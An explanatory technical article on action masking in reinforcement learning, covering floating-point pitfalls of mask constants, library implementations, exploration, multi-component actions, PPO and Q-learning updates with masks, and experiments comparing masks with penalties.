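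Rounding can make a large additive bias act like a replacement mask, which overwrites the logit. Near $10^8$, float32 can represent only multiples of 8, so adding $-10^8$ to a logit of 3 gives exactly $-10^8$. With a bias near the most negative finite float32 value, any realistic logit is lost in the same way.

Minus infinity is the cleanest choice for picking an action, since the probability is exactly zero in every format, but it causes trouble elsewhere in training. Many training methods reward a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices:

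$$H(\pi)=-\sum_i \pi(a_i)\log\pi(a_i)$$

With a bias of minus infinity, a masked action has probability zero and log-probability minus infinity. Entropy sums the product of the two over all actions. For a masked action this product is zero by convention, but floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"), which makes the whole sum NaN. A finite bias such as $-10^8$ avoids this because zero times $-10^8$ is zero.

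The KL divergence between an old and a new policy has the same problem, because the program would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity. If both policies have the same mask, the program can skip those terms. If the masks differ, an action that the old policy could take and the new one cannot makes the divergence infinite, and skipping the term would hide the mismatch. In a forum thread, *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a user reports that the KL term and the total loss both became infinite after masking, and blames the mask for changing the distribution so severely. This would happen if the mask differed between collecting an action and updating on it, though nobody in the thread found the cause.

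Adding the bias to the logits before the softmax is safer than multiplying the finished probabilities by zeros and ones. A user who tried multiplying in *Proper way to mask softmax/log_softmax output* sometimes got NaN or minus infinity, followed by a crash. Underflow can cause this. If the only allowed action's logit is 110 below a disallowed one's, float32 softmax rounds the allowed action's probability to zero. Multiplying by the mask removes the remaining probability, and rescaling divides zero by zero. Masking the logits first gives the allowed action a probability of 1.

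### Constants and safeguards in three libraries

Programmers rarely write the masking step from scratch. Three libraries that commonly supply it do not all use the same constant for the bias: SB3-Contrib, an add-on to the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3; RLlib, part of the Ray framework for distributed computing; and TorchRL, PyTorch's own reinforcement learning library.

rllyryan (2023), in *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs*, quotes SB3-Contrib's masking function in a question to its developers. The function replaces disallowed logits with $-10^8$, created in the format of the logits, so the float16 problem applies to it. RLlib's example takes the logarithm of the mask, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into minus infinity, raises minus infinity to the lowest float32 number, and adds the result to the logits. *Simple multi agent setup with action masking problems*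 reproduces that code. TorchRL fills in minus infinity by default. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.distributions.discrete*, its entropy function first swaps the masked values for the lowest finite number of the format, which prevents the NaN. poke-env's *Reinforcement learning with Stable-Baselines3*, a guide to training agents for Pokémon battles, also uses minus infinity.

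RLlib adds the logarithm of the mask to the logits and, since $e^{l+\log m}=m\,e^{l}$, this multiplies each action's weight by its mask value. A value between 0 and 1 therefore makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. The data that the forum user printed next to the error message contains the mask values 0.93 and 0.15. If these had reached the masking step, the second action would have kept 15 per cent of its weight. Converting the mask to true-or-false values beforehand prevents this.

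The libraries also differ when the mask disallows everything:

| Code | Kind of mask | Constant | Result if every action is disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB3-Contrib, as quoted in 2023 | replacement | $-10^8$ | even choice among all actions |
| RLlib's example | additive | lowest float32 number | even choice among all actions |
| TorchRL | replacement | minus infinity | undefined |

When every action is forbidden, RLlib's additive bias produces a uniform policy rather than the unmasked one, because float32 rounding erases the network's scores. With 40 actions, each gets a probability of 0.025, and the robot keeps acting with no sign of a fault. An undefined result (NaN) is safer, because the program can detect it and switch to its fallback action. In the quoted versions, neither SB3-Contrib's function nor RLlib's module checks beforehand whether the mask allows any action. However, the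 environment in RLlib's example raises an error whenever it receives a disallowed action. This also catches the all-masked case, since any action the policy picks is then disallowed.

The example in PyTorch's *ActionMask* ends the episode when no action is left, which works in a simulation. Gymnasium, the standard interface between agents and simulated environments, has a function that draws random actions under a mask. If the mask allows no actions, the function returns the first action on the list without warning. A robot whose first action is "north" would then drive north, so listing "stop" first is a simple precaution.

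A validity check can fail even when the mask is correct. SB3-Contrib's release notes describe a crash in the masking function for large action spaces. Rounding errors in float32 made the stored probabilities add up to slightly more or less than 1, so PyTorch's validity test rejected them. The fix was released in April 2026, according to Stable-Baselines3. Disabling the test would also have stopped the crash, but real errors could then go unnoticed.

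### Temperature, top-k sampling and exploration

A program often applies other steps besides a softmax to turn the network's scores into an action, and the order of the steps can undo a mask.

The program divides all logits by the temperature $T$, and a value above 1 makes the choices more random. If the program adds the bias before dividing, it divides the bias too, and the bound becomes $k\,e^{(d-B)/T}$. In the example with $k=40$, $d=10$ and $B=20$, a temperature of 2 raises the bound from 0.0018 to 0.27. If the program adds the bias after dividing, the bound is $k\,e^{d/T-B}$, or about 0.00001 in the same example. A replacement value of $-10^8$ works in either order, because it is still large enough after being halved.

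The mask should be applied after temperature scaling and before top-k sampling, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring actions and draws from those. Suppose the robot's logits are 5 for east, 4 for south, 1 for north and 0 for west, and the mask disallows east and south. If the program keeps the top two actions before masking, it keeps east and south, and the mask then removes both. Masking first leaves north and west to draw from.

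Exploration can select disallowed actions even when the mask is perfect. Epsilon-greedy, a common scheme, replaces the chosen action with a random one in a small share $\varepsilon$ of steps. If the random draw ignores the mask, it can pick disallowed actions however large the bias is. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 40 of 50 actions disallowed, the agent takes a disallowed action in 8 per cent of all steps.

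When actions have a single component, Ray's RLlib excludes an action from the random draw only if its Q-value is at or below the lowest float32 number. Masking Q-values with $-10^8$ therefore leaves the disallowed actions in the draw, because $-10^8$ is above that threshold. For actions with several components, RLlib draws from the entire action space, and a comment in the source code marks masking as still to do.

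In TorchRL, the user has to turn the mask on. PyTorch's *EGreedyModule* draws random actions from a description of the action space, and it applies the current mask to that description only if the user gives the mask's name in an optional setting. No name is set by default, and the same is true of the older version described in PyTorch's *EGreedyWrapper*.

Just before the robot moves, the program looks up the final action in the mask and uses the fallback if it finds a 0. This check takes almost no compute, and it catches disallowed actions whether they come from a weak bias, a wrong order of steps or unmasked exploration. It has to use the mask for the current state, because an old mask may allow a square that someone has since entered.

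### Calls that leave the mask out

A trained network does not contain its mask, so every program that uses the network has to supply one. SB3-Contrib's documentation page *Maskable PPO* explains that outside of learning, users pass masks manually and may omit them. If a programmer forgets to pass the mask when requesting an action, the trained model returns one from the unmasked policy without raising an error.

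According to the same documentation, evaluating a masked model properly requires SB3-Contrib's own evaluation functions instead of the standard ones. Stable-Baselines3's tool for checking a new environment, `check_env`, sends a random action and ignores the mask. This is harmless in simulation but unsafe if the environment moves a real robot.

Forum posts suggest that masks also get lost between the environment and the network. In *Official action mask PPO example can't work*, a user of Ray 2.44.1 writes that the mask did not seem to reach the code that collects experience with the new programming interface, although the old interface worked. In *Any examples of multi-agent with action maksing inference?*, another user loads a trained policy from a file and adds the bias by hand before each choice. These are individual reports, and either problem might lie in the user's own code. The final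 check for a safety mask is better placed in the program that drives the motors, where no caller can skip it.

### Actions with several components

Many systems choose an action in parts. A robot might pick a direction and a speed, with a separate list of logits for each. This keeps the network small, but a separate mask for each list cannot express every rule.

Suppose a robot can move east or north, slowly or fast, and the rule forbids moving east fast because there are people on that side. Three combinations remain: east slowly, north slowly and north fast. The direction mask has to allow east because moving east slowly is safe, and the speed mask has to allow fast because moving north fast is safe. Together the masks also allow moving east fast, and a policy with equal logits picks that a quarter of the time. Separate masks can block it only by disallowing east or fast altogether, which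 also removes a safe combination. In general, separate masks can represent an allowed set only if every allowed value of one component can be combined with every allowed value of the other.

Gymnasium's random sampling for multi-component actions takes one mask per component and has this limitation. If a mask allows no values for a component, the sampler picks that component's smallest value without warning, as it does for single actions.

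The direct solution is to treat every combination as a separate action. This robot then has four logits, and the mask can exclude exactly one of them. As *ActionMask* describes, TorchRL does this automatically for some board games. If the action is a row and a column, each from 1 to 5, and the mask is a 5 by 5 grid, the library converts the action into a single choice among 25.

The list soon becomes too long. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang and colleagues split an order into eight components: the unit's square, the type of action, and six parameters such as the direction to move in. On a 16 by 16 map, the component sizes they list multiply to about 135 million combinations, but they add up to only 334 logits. (The paper itself gives 50 million and 301, which do not match its own list.)

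The other solution is to choose the components one after the other and compute each mask from the choices already made:

$$\pi(a_1,a_2\mid s)=\pi(a_1\mid s)\;\pi(a_2\mid s,a_1)$$

The robot picks a direction first. The speed mask then disallows fast if the direction is east and allows both speeds if it is north. The direction mask must exclude any direction that has no allowed speed, or the robot could pick a direction and then have no speed to choose.

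The two solutions enforce the same rule but give different policies. With equal logits, a mask on the combined list gives each of the three remaining combinations a probability of one third. Choosing in sequence gives "east slowly" a probability of one half, because east is chosen half the time and then only one speed is allowed. The two northern combinations get a quarter each. The training update has to use the probabilities from the method that chose the action.

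Huang and colleagues tested a sequential design on the full game. The policy first picks a unit under a mask of available units. The program then gets from the game a 78-entry mask covering the action types and parameters available to that unit. Masking only the action type had little effect on performance, while the full mask improved it considerably. The researchers suspect that this explains why masking had made less difference in StarCraft II, whose interface leaves the arguments of commands unmasked.

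Rules that involve several units at once raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the paper's alternative design, Gridnet, the policy gives orders to every square of the map in one step. The masks all describe the map before any unit has moved, so two workers may each be allowed to enter the same empty square. The sequential design simulates the result of each order before choosing the next, so later masks can reflect earlier orders. This requires one run of the network per unit, and Huang and colleagues note that Gridnet is faster when a player owns many units.

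## Training with the mask in place

During training, the program samples each action from the masked distribution and later uses that action's probability to calculate how to change the network's weights. It has to apply the same mask in both steps.

### The gradient of one choice

Call the chosen action $a_c$. The logarithm of its softmax probability is

$$\log\pi(a_c\mid s)=l_c-\log\sum_j e^{l_j}$$

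To see how this changes with a logit $l_i$, differentiate the two terms. The first gives 1 if $i=c$ and 0 otherwise. The second gives $-e^{l_i}/\sum_j e^{l_j}$, which is minus the probability of $a_i$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(a_c\mid s)}{\partial l_i}=\mathbf{1}[i=c]-\pi(a_i\mid s)$$

The update multiplies the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the logits by the return. After a positive return, it raises the chosen action's logit and lowers the logit of every other action in proportion to that action's probability. The entries of the gradient always add up to zero.

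In the example with four logits of 1.0, suppose the policy picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. Each probability is 0.25, so the gradient is

$$[\,0.75,\;-0.25,\;-0.25,\;-0.25\,]$$

Now disallow the third action with a replacement mask. The softmax receives the constant $M$ in place of $l_3$, so changing $l_3$ changes nothing and its derivative is zero. The derivation for the other three is the same as before, with the masked probabilities of 0.33:

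$$[\,0.67,\;-0.33,\;0,\;-0.33\,]$$

Huang and Ontañón report both vectors correctly, but their general formula has a wrong index. For each unchosen action, it uses the probability of the chosen action instead of the unchosen action's own. This makes no difference in the unmasked case, where the logits are equal. With the mask, the formula would give the disallowed action −0.33 instead of 0. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) give the formula with the correct indices in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*.

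With an additive bias, the derivative with respect to a disallowed logit is minus that action's masked probability, which is zero only once the probability underflows. A replacement mask makes this derivative exactly zero, even if $M$ is so moderate that the policy sometimes picks the disallowed action. If that action is rewarded, the update cannot raise its logit, but it lowers all the allowed ones, so the disallowed action still becomes more likely. This is another reason to choose an $M$ far below any real logit.

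The zero also means that the update never teaches the network directly which actions the mask excludes. Lassoued and colleagues, who schedule jobs on factory machines, therefore try adding a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\lambda\sum_{a\in D}\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the set of disallowed actions, $\pi$ is the unmasked policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single disallowed action of probability $p$, the penalty lowers its logit by $\lambda p(1-p)$ per unit of step size, which is $0.19\lambda$ at $p=0.25$ but only about $0.01\lambda$ at $p=0.01$. Because this decrease shrinks as $p$ does, $p$ eventually falls only in proportion to one over the number of updates. If the logits moved independently and $\lambda$ times the step size were 1, reducing $p$ to one in a billion would take about a billion updates. The penalty can make a network less dependent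 on its mask, but it cannot replace the mask where a single disallowed action matters.

### What the gradient belongs to

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed from the masked probabilities is the policy gradient of the masked policy, so the usual theory of policy gradients still applies. This isn't obvious, because the mask seems to interfere from outside.

The proof treats the network and the mask as one policy. In any given state, the mask either passes a logit through unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in the network's weights. The policy gradient theorem requires nothing more of a policy. (The mask must not depend on the weights being trained. If it keeps only the network's top-scoring actions, for example, a tiny change in the weights can switch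 an action off, and the probability jumps.)

As a check, suppose every allowed action in the four-action example earns a reward of 1. Then all policies are equally good, so the true gradient is zero. A single sample still gives a nonzero vector such as $[0.67,-0.33,0,-0.33]$, but the three allowed actions are equally likely, and their vectors average to zero in every position.

Naive masking fails this check. It samples with the mask but computes the update as if there had been none. The policy still picks each allowed action a third of the time, but each pick now contributes an unmasked vector such as $[0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25]$. The average is

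$$[\,0.08,\;0.08,\;-0.25,\;0.08\,]$$

The update lowers the disallowed logit even though the agent never tried that action. If every reward were −1, the update would raise that logit by the same amount. When all allowed actions have the same return $G$, the average naive update is $G\,(\pi_m-\pi)$, where $\pi_m$ and $\pi$ are the masked and unmasked probabilities.

Most programs reduce this error as a side effect of replacing the return with the advantage $\hat A$, which is the return minus an estimate of the state's value. If the estimate were exact, the advantages would average zero over the masked policy's choices, and the naive and masked updates would agree on average before the weights have changed. The estimate is always somewhat wrong, however. An error that is the same for all actions in a state adds noise to both updates, but it shifts the average update only under naive masking.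 Huang and Ontañón measured far larger changes between successive policies under naive masking than under proper masking.

The proposition holds regardless of which actions the mask excludes. If you swapped the ones and zeros in every mask, the robot at the walkway would still get a correct gradient, but for a policy that can make only the moves it should avoid. The result therefore doesn't show that the masked policy is safe, that training will be faster, or that the best policy under the mask is as good as the best one without it.

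Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a small example of such a loss in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*. They train a network with PPO to divide indivisible items, one at a time, among people who value them alike. After every item, the mask enforces a fairness rule that nobody may hold a bundle worth more than another person's even after one item is removed from it. The score is the geometric mean of the values of the people's final bundles.

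Suppose two people share items worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, in that order. The best division gives both threes to one person and the three twos to the other, for a score of 6. The mask rules this out because it breaks the rule after the second item, when one person has 6 and the other has nothing. The mask forces the threes apart, and every permitted sequence then ends in 7 and 5, with a score of $\sqrt{35}\approx5.92$. The true policy gradient is zero because no choice affects the score. Training still behaves as the proposition describes, but it cannot recover the 1.4 per cent lost to the mask.

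### Storing the mask and applying it again

Because PPO reuses each batch of experience while the weights change, it compares the current probability of each action with the probability at the time the policy chose it. For a masked policy this ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_m^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_m^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

and PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

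where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Huang and Ontañón use $\epsilon=0.2$, and Yang and colleagues use 0.1.

The program has to store the mask with each action and apply that same mask whenever it recalculates the action's probability. Yang and colleagues show what a calculation without the mask would get wrong. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions. The masked probability of an allowed action is its unmasked probability divided by $Z$, so

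$$\rho=\frac{\pi^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{new}}}$$

The unmasked ratio is correct only if $Z$ stays the same. Suppose the robot next to the walkway may go north or west, and the unmasked policy gives each a probability of 0.25 and the two disallowed directions a combined 0.5. With the mask, north has probability 0.5, and the robot goes north.

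The program can now include or omit the mask in each half of the ratio. The table shows the result before any weight has changed, when the correct value is 1, and the effect with $\epsilon=0.2$:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked, 0.5 | masked, 0.5 | 1 | correct |
| masked, 0.5 | unmasked, 0.25 | 0.5 | bad outcomes have no effect, good ones count half |
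| unmasked, 0.25 | masked, 0.5 | 2 | good outcomes have no effect, bad ones count double |
| unmasked, 0.25 | unmasked, 0.25 | 1 | correct at first, then drifts |

The second row shows what happens when a program saves the masked probability as it picks the action but omits the mask in the update. A bad outcome should make north less likely, but the ratio starts at 0.5, already below PPO's lower limit, so PPO doesn't reduce the probability. After a good outcome, PPO barely limits the size of the update, because the unmasked probability of north can rise from 0.25 to 0.6 before the ratio reaches the upper limit of 1.2.

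In the last row, the problem starts when the weights change. Suppose training in other states changes the shared weights so that the combined unmasked probability of the disallowed directions rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and north and west fall from 0.25 to 0.2 each. The mask still leaves north and west at 0.5 each, so the robot's behaviour in this state is unchanged. The correct ratio is therefore 1, but the unmasked ratio is 0.8. With the limits that Yang and colleagues use, PPO would then not learn from any bad outcome of going north.

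The error multiplies when an action has several components. The log-probability of the whole action is the sum of the components' log-probabilities, so the ratio is the product of the components' ratios. With eight components and $Z=0.5$ for each, leaving the masks out of the new probability gives a starting ratio of $0.5^8$, or about 0.004. The program must store the mask of every component. If it chose the components in sequence, it must store the masks that resulted from the earlier choices.

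Recomputing the mask during the update is risky, because the people around the robot have moved by then and the saved observation may not contain their earlier positions. A mask from a learned model, like the one that reads puzzle boards from images, can also change as the model trains. Storing the masks takes little memory. Yang and colleagues collect up to 32 steps from each of 64 simulations, with at most 20 people to choose from, so the masks for a batch have at most 40,960 entries.

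A common mistake is to store the mask that arrives with the result of an action, which belongs to the next state. If that mask disallows the action just taken, the action's new probability is zero and so is its ratio to the old probability. The sample then contributes nothing to the policy update, and no error message appears.

Most of these faults can be detected by checking the probability ratios before the first weight change on a new batch. The old and new policies are identical at that point, so every ratio should be 1 apart from rounding. This test misses the fault in the last row of the table, where both probabilities lack the mask. A second test catches that fault by checking that the gradient for each disallowed logit is zero when training on a single state. The rule for masking also applies to any other change to the sampling distribution, including in language models, where *Beyond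 Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects for modified sampling with an additional probability ratio.

### What the value estimate measures

PPO usually trains a second output, the critic, to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state. The critic is trained on the masked policy's returns, so it estimates values under that policy. At the start of the walkway, it should therefore learn the detour's value of 0.35, not the walkway's 0.59.

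The critic's output doesn't need masking, because the critic scores states, not actions, but it may need the mask as an input. If the mask allows the walkway whenever it is empty, but the observation doesn't include the people on it, the critic gives both situations the same value. If the walkway is open half the time, that value is the average, 0.47. Whenever the walkway is closed, the detour then scores 0.12 below the critic's estimate, even though it is the best allowed route.

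As long as the update uses the masked gradient, that error cancels on average within the state. It does not cancel in the step before. Yang and colleagues, like most users of PPO, build the advantage from one-step errors of the form

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If the critic overestimates $V(s_{t+1})$, the policy update favours whichever action leads to that state. The same thing happens if a designer tightens the mask partway through training. An action that leads to the walkway's entrance is still valued at $0.9\times0.59=0.53$ until new returns bring the critic's estimate down.

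### Entropy and KL divergence over the allowed actions

PPO usually adds a small entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring, and the bonus has to use the masked probabilities. Suppose the unmasked policy gives north a probability of 0.5, west almost 0, and the two disallowed directions 0.25 each. Its entropy is 1.04, out of a possible 1.39 for four actions. But the masked robot almost always goes north, so the entropy of its choices is nearly zero. A bonus on the unmasked entropy would largely reward the policy for spreading probability over actions it can never take. It would also change the disallowed logits, which the masked gradient does not change.

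With $k$ allowed actions, the policy's entropy is at most $\log k$, so it is zero when only one action is allowed. The logged entropy can therefore fall during training because the robot reaches more restricted states, even if it explores as much as before where it has a choice. Dividing each state's entropy by $\log k$, and leaving out states with a single allowed action, makes the curve easier to interpret.

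The KL divergence between the old and new policies should also be computed from the masked probabilities. In the example where the total probability of the disallowed directions rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the unmasked divergence is 0.02 and the masked divergence is zero. A program that stops updating once the unmasked divergence passes a small limit could stop early because of a change that doesn't affect behaviour.

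Mismatched masks may make the divergence infinite in one direction only. Suppose the old mask allowed north and west, with probability 0.5 each, and the update's mask allows only west. The divergence of the old policy from the new is infinite, while the reverse divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69. With a finite replacement value of $-10^8$, the infinite result becomes about 50 million, which is still far larger than every other term in the loss. With the lowest float32 number, one such term is about $1.7\times10^{38}$, and three of them add up to more than float32 can hold.

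In *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a user reports an infinite loss and asks whether to set the weight of the KL penalty to zero and rely on clipping alone. If mismatched masks are the cause, this would remove the infinite loss but leave the probability ratios wrong. It is better to keep the penalty, at least until the masks match, because an infinite loss can reveal the mismatch.

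### Q-learning

An algorithm that learns Q-values compares its estimate for an action with a target built from the next state $s'$. With a mask, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,m(s',a')=1}Q(s',a')$$

Krasowski and colleagues explain that the same mask applies to the choice of action. If a robot's program omits the mask at that step, the robot takes disallowed actions. The damage from leaving the mask out of the target is less obvious.

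Take the entrance of the walkway as $s'$, with two actions. The walkway is disallowed and has a Q-value of 0.59, and the detour is allowed and has a Q-value of 0.35. One step earlier, the robot can either move to this entrance or take another aisle that delivers the parcel in eight steps, which is worth 0.43. The target for moving to the entrance depends on the mask:

$$0.9\times\max(0.59,\,0.35)=0.53\qquad\text{without the mask}$$

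$$0.9\times0.35=0.31\qquad\text{with the mask}$$

Without the mask in the target, the robot chooses the entrance to the other aisle. There the mask blocks the walkway, so the robot takes the detour and the delivery takes 11 steps instead of 8. Every action is allowed, so a log of mask violations would have no entries for this delivery.

More training doesn't correct this. Ordinary Q-learning eventually tries an overrated action and lowers its value, but here the robot never takes the walkway, so no new experience lowers the 0.59. The number doesn't have to be realistic, because a neural network produces a Q-value for every action, including those it has never trained on, and the maximum selects those that happen to be too high. The error then spreads backwards to the states that lead to the entrance.

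Convergence has stronger theoretical support when the target uses the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Keane and co-workers that masked value-based learning converges under contraction assumptions. The idea is that if no entry in a table of Q-values is wrong by more than $e$, the maximum over any fixed set of entries is wrong by at most $e$, and the target by at most $\gamma e$. Each round of updates over the whole table therefore reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, and the values approach the best that the allowed actions can achieve. This guarantee does not generally extend to neural networks, where one update changes many values at once.

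Q-learning programs usually keep old experience and reuse it many times, so they have to store the next state's mask with each step. If that mask allows no action, there are no allowed Q-values to take the maximum over. A program that masks Q-values with $-10^8$ would produce a target of about −90 million at a discount factor of 0.9, and one such target can ruin the network's other estimates. The target should instead use the value of the fallback action, or only the immediate reward if the episode ends there.

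## What masking does to learning, and what happens when the mask is removed

The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty. The policy may choose any action, and the environment subtracts from the reward when the action is disallowed. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty. At the walkway, the short route is worth 0.59 and the detour 0.35, so a single penalty on the first step has to exceed 0.24 to make the detour the better choice. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot would learn to take the walkway anyway. A penalty of 1 is large enough, but the robot learns about it only by entering the walkway, probably many times. Constrained reinforcement learning methods can adjust the size during training, but most still learn from violations.

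### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in μRTS, in an experiment first posted in June 2020 and published in 2022. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 time steps on 4×4, 10×10, 16×16 and 24×24 maps, with four runs for each setting. The agent had to send a worker to harvest resources and carry them to a base, and it received a reward of 1 for each harvest and each delivery. A game lasted at most 200 steps.

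Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for every invalid order. Others trained with a mask, or with naive masking, which samples with the mask but leaves it out of the update. The researchers also evaluated the masked agents without their mask. The mask covered only two of an order's eight components, the unit and the attack target, but it removed most of the invalid orders because those two components have lists of options that grow with the map.

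The average returns over the last ten games were as follows:

| Training | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Mask in training only | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

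With the mask, agents reached a return of 40 on every map, after 9 per cent of the training time on the smallest map and 18 per cent on the largest. (The paper's text gives roughly 12 per cent for all maps, which doesn't match its table.) On maps of 10 by 10 and larger, none of the penalties produced an average return above 1.

The penalised agents did find resources. On the largest map, they earned their first reward after 7,000 to 9,600 steps, compared with about 350 for the masked agents, but they didn't build on it in the more than 490,000 steps that remained. On the 10 by 10 map with a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned to stop selecting invalid units altogether, but they didn't learn the task and still earned nothing. With a penalty of 0 on the largest map, about 198 of the 200 orders in each game went to invalid squares.

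The size of the penalty mattered less than one might expect. An agent that picks squares at random on the largest map gives about 199 invalid orders per game. At a penalty of 1, these subtract 199 points from its score, so the single point for a harvest barely affects the total. At 0.01 they subtract only 2 points, but the agent still has to find the right combination of unit, order and direction by chance often enough to learn it. Huang and Ontañón say the penalty is difficult to tune and suspect that the largest one discouraged exploration.

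Each setting was run only four times, and an average can hide very different outcomes. The average return of 30 for a penalty of 0.1 on the smallest map could come from three runs that solved the task and one that earned nothing. The gap on the larger maps is far too wide to be explained by variation between runs.

Naive masking did better here than expected, given its incorrect gradient. On the smallest map it beat the proper mask, because agents learned to cross the map and harvest more resources on the other side. Its disadvantage appeared as the map grew. On the largest map, the naive agents needed 49 per cent of the training time to reach a score of 40, and their final average was slightly below that. A programmer who tested only on a small map would have had no reason to look for the incorrect gradient.

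Penalties work better when the list of actions is short. *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, by Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, describes agents trained to assign computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers, with two to five servers to choose from. An assignment was infeasible if the server lacked capacity, or if the task needed to move and the agent left it where it was. One group of agents trained with a mask and the other with a penalty, but the network, optimiser and reward were otherwise the same. The masked agents levelled off at a reward of around 280 after about 500,000 steps, while the penalised agents took about 900,000 steps to level off at 240 to 250.

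The penalised agents learned most of the rule. Close to 65 per cent of their choices were infeasible early in training, but only about 3 per cent were by the end. In this simulation an infeasible choice only reduces the agent's reward, but 3 per cent would be far too many if each one could hurt somebody.

### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

In μRTS, much of the trouble comes from blind search, because the agent rarely selects a valid unit by chance. Zabounidis and colleagues identify another cause that applies even when the environment imposes no penalty. An update that makes an action less likely where it is useless can also do so in places the agent has not reached yet, including the one place where it needs that action.

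The main example comes from Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, crafts tools and descends through nine floors. Typically, five to eight of its 43 actions are valid at any moment. "Descend" is valid only when the agent is on a ladder leading down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise it does nothing and wastes a step.

Suppose the network describes each state by two features, one that equals 1 everywhere and one that equals 1 only on a ladder, so a corridor is $(1,0)$ and a ladder is $(1,1)$. The logit of "descend" is a weighted sum of the two. While the agent is in the corridors, training lowers the weight on the first feature, because choosing "descend" there wastes time. The ladder shares that feature, so the logit falls by the same amount there. A larger weight on the second feature could offset this drop, but that weight doesn't change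 until the agent stands on a ladder.

The theorem generalises this example. Each logit is a weighted sum $l_a(s)=\phi(s)^\top w_a$, where all actions use the same features $\phi(s)$ and each has its own weights $w_a$. On average, the policy gradient changes the logit of $a$ in a visited state in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$, where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action. Suppose $a$ is invalid, with a negative advantage, in every state visited so far. One update with learning rate $\eta$ then lowers its logit in an unvisited state $s^*$ by

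$$\kappa_t=\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

The changes to all the logits in $s^*$ add up to zero, so if one falls, others must rise. It follows that the denominator of the softmax never drops below its starting value. If the $n$ actions started out equally likely, the probability of $a$ after $T$ updates satisfies

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{t<T}\kappa_t$$

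With 43 actions, "descend" starts at 0.023. A total decrease of 5.4 in its logit is enough to bring it down to 0.0001.

The theorem has two conditions. The features of $s^*$ must overlap with those of the visited states, so that $\kappa_t$ is positive, and the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one by some margin in every visited state. In the example, the feature that equals 1 everywhere provides the overlap.

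In the preprint, this second condition is too weak for the proof. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among three actions with Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the invalid action is the one worth 0.5. That action is worse than the best valid action but exactly average, so its advantage is zero and the expected update does not change its logit. The lemma meant to show that the advantage is negative has a reversed inequality. The proof works if the invalid action is worse than the policy's average in the visited states. That is plausible once an agent has learned to use its steps well, but less certain early in training, when many valid actions are no better than doing nothing.

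A harmful action that earns reward, such as entering the walkway, has a positive advantage. Without a mask, the update therefore raises the action's logit, and the shared weights also raise it at walkways the robot has never visited. The robot would then become more likely to enter those walkways too, through the same mechanism that makes an unmasked agent forget how to use a ladder.

An entropy bonus puts a lower limit on how far suppression can reduce an action's probability, but the limit can be too small to offer any protection. The limit that Zabounidis and colleagues derive in the preprint is $e^{-10{,}000}$ for a maximum reward of 1, an entropy weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99. In the version published later in 2026, they describe the bonus as reactive. It gives no direct update in a state that the agent has not visited, and after a visit it opposes suppression only once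 the probability is small enough.

The published abstract also describes the decay as exponential in the number of updates, but the preprint's bound is exponential in $K_T$, which is weaker. Each $\kappa_t$ contains the action's own probability in the visited states, so $K_T$ grows more slowly as the action becomes rare there.

In unmasked training on Craftax, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, which is about 12,000 weight updates at the paper's settings. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In a separate run reported in the appendix, the probability fell less, to below 0.001. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a game of rooms and doors with 11 actions, the probability of "open door" fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both actions kept a probability of about 0.5 or more where they were valid.

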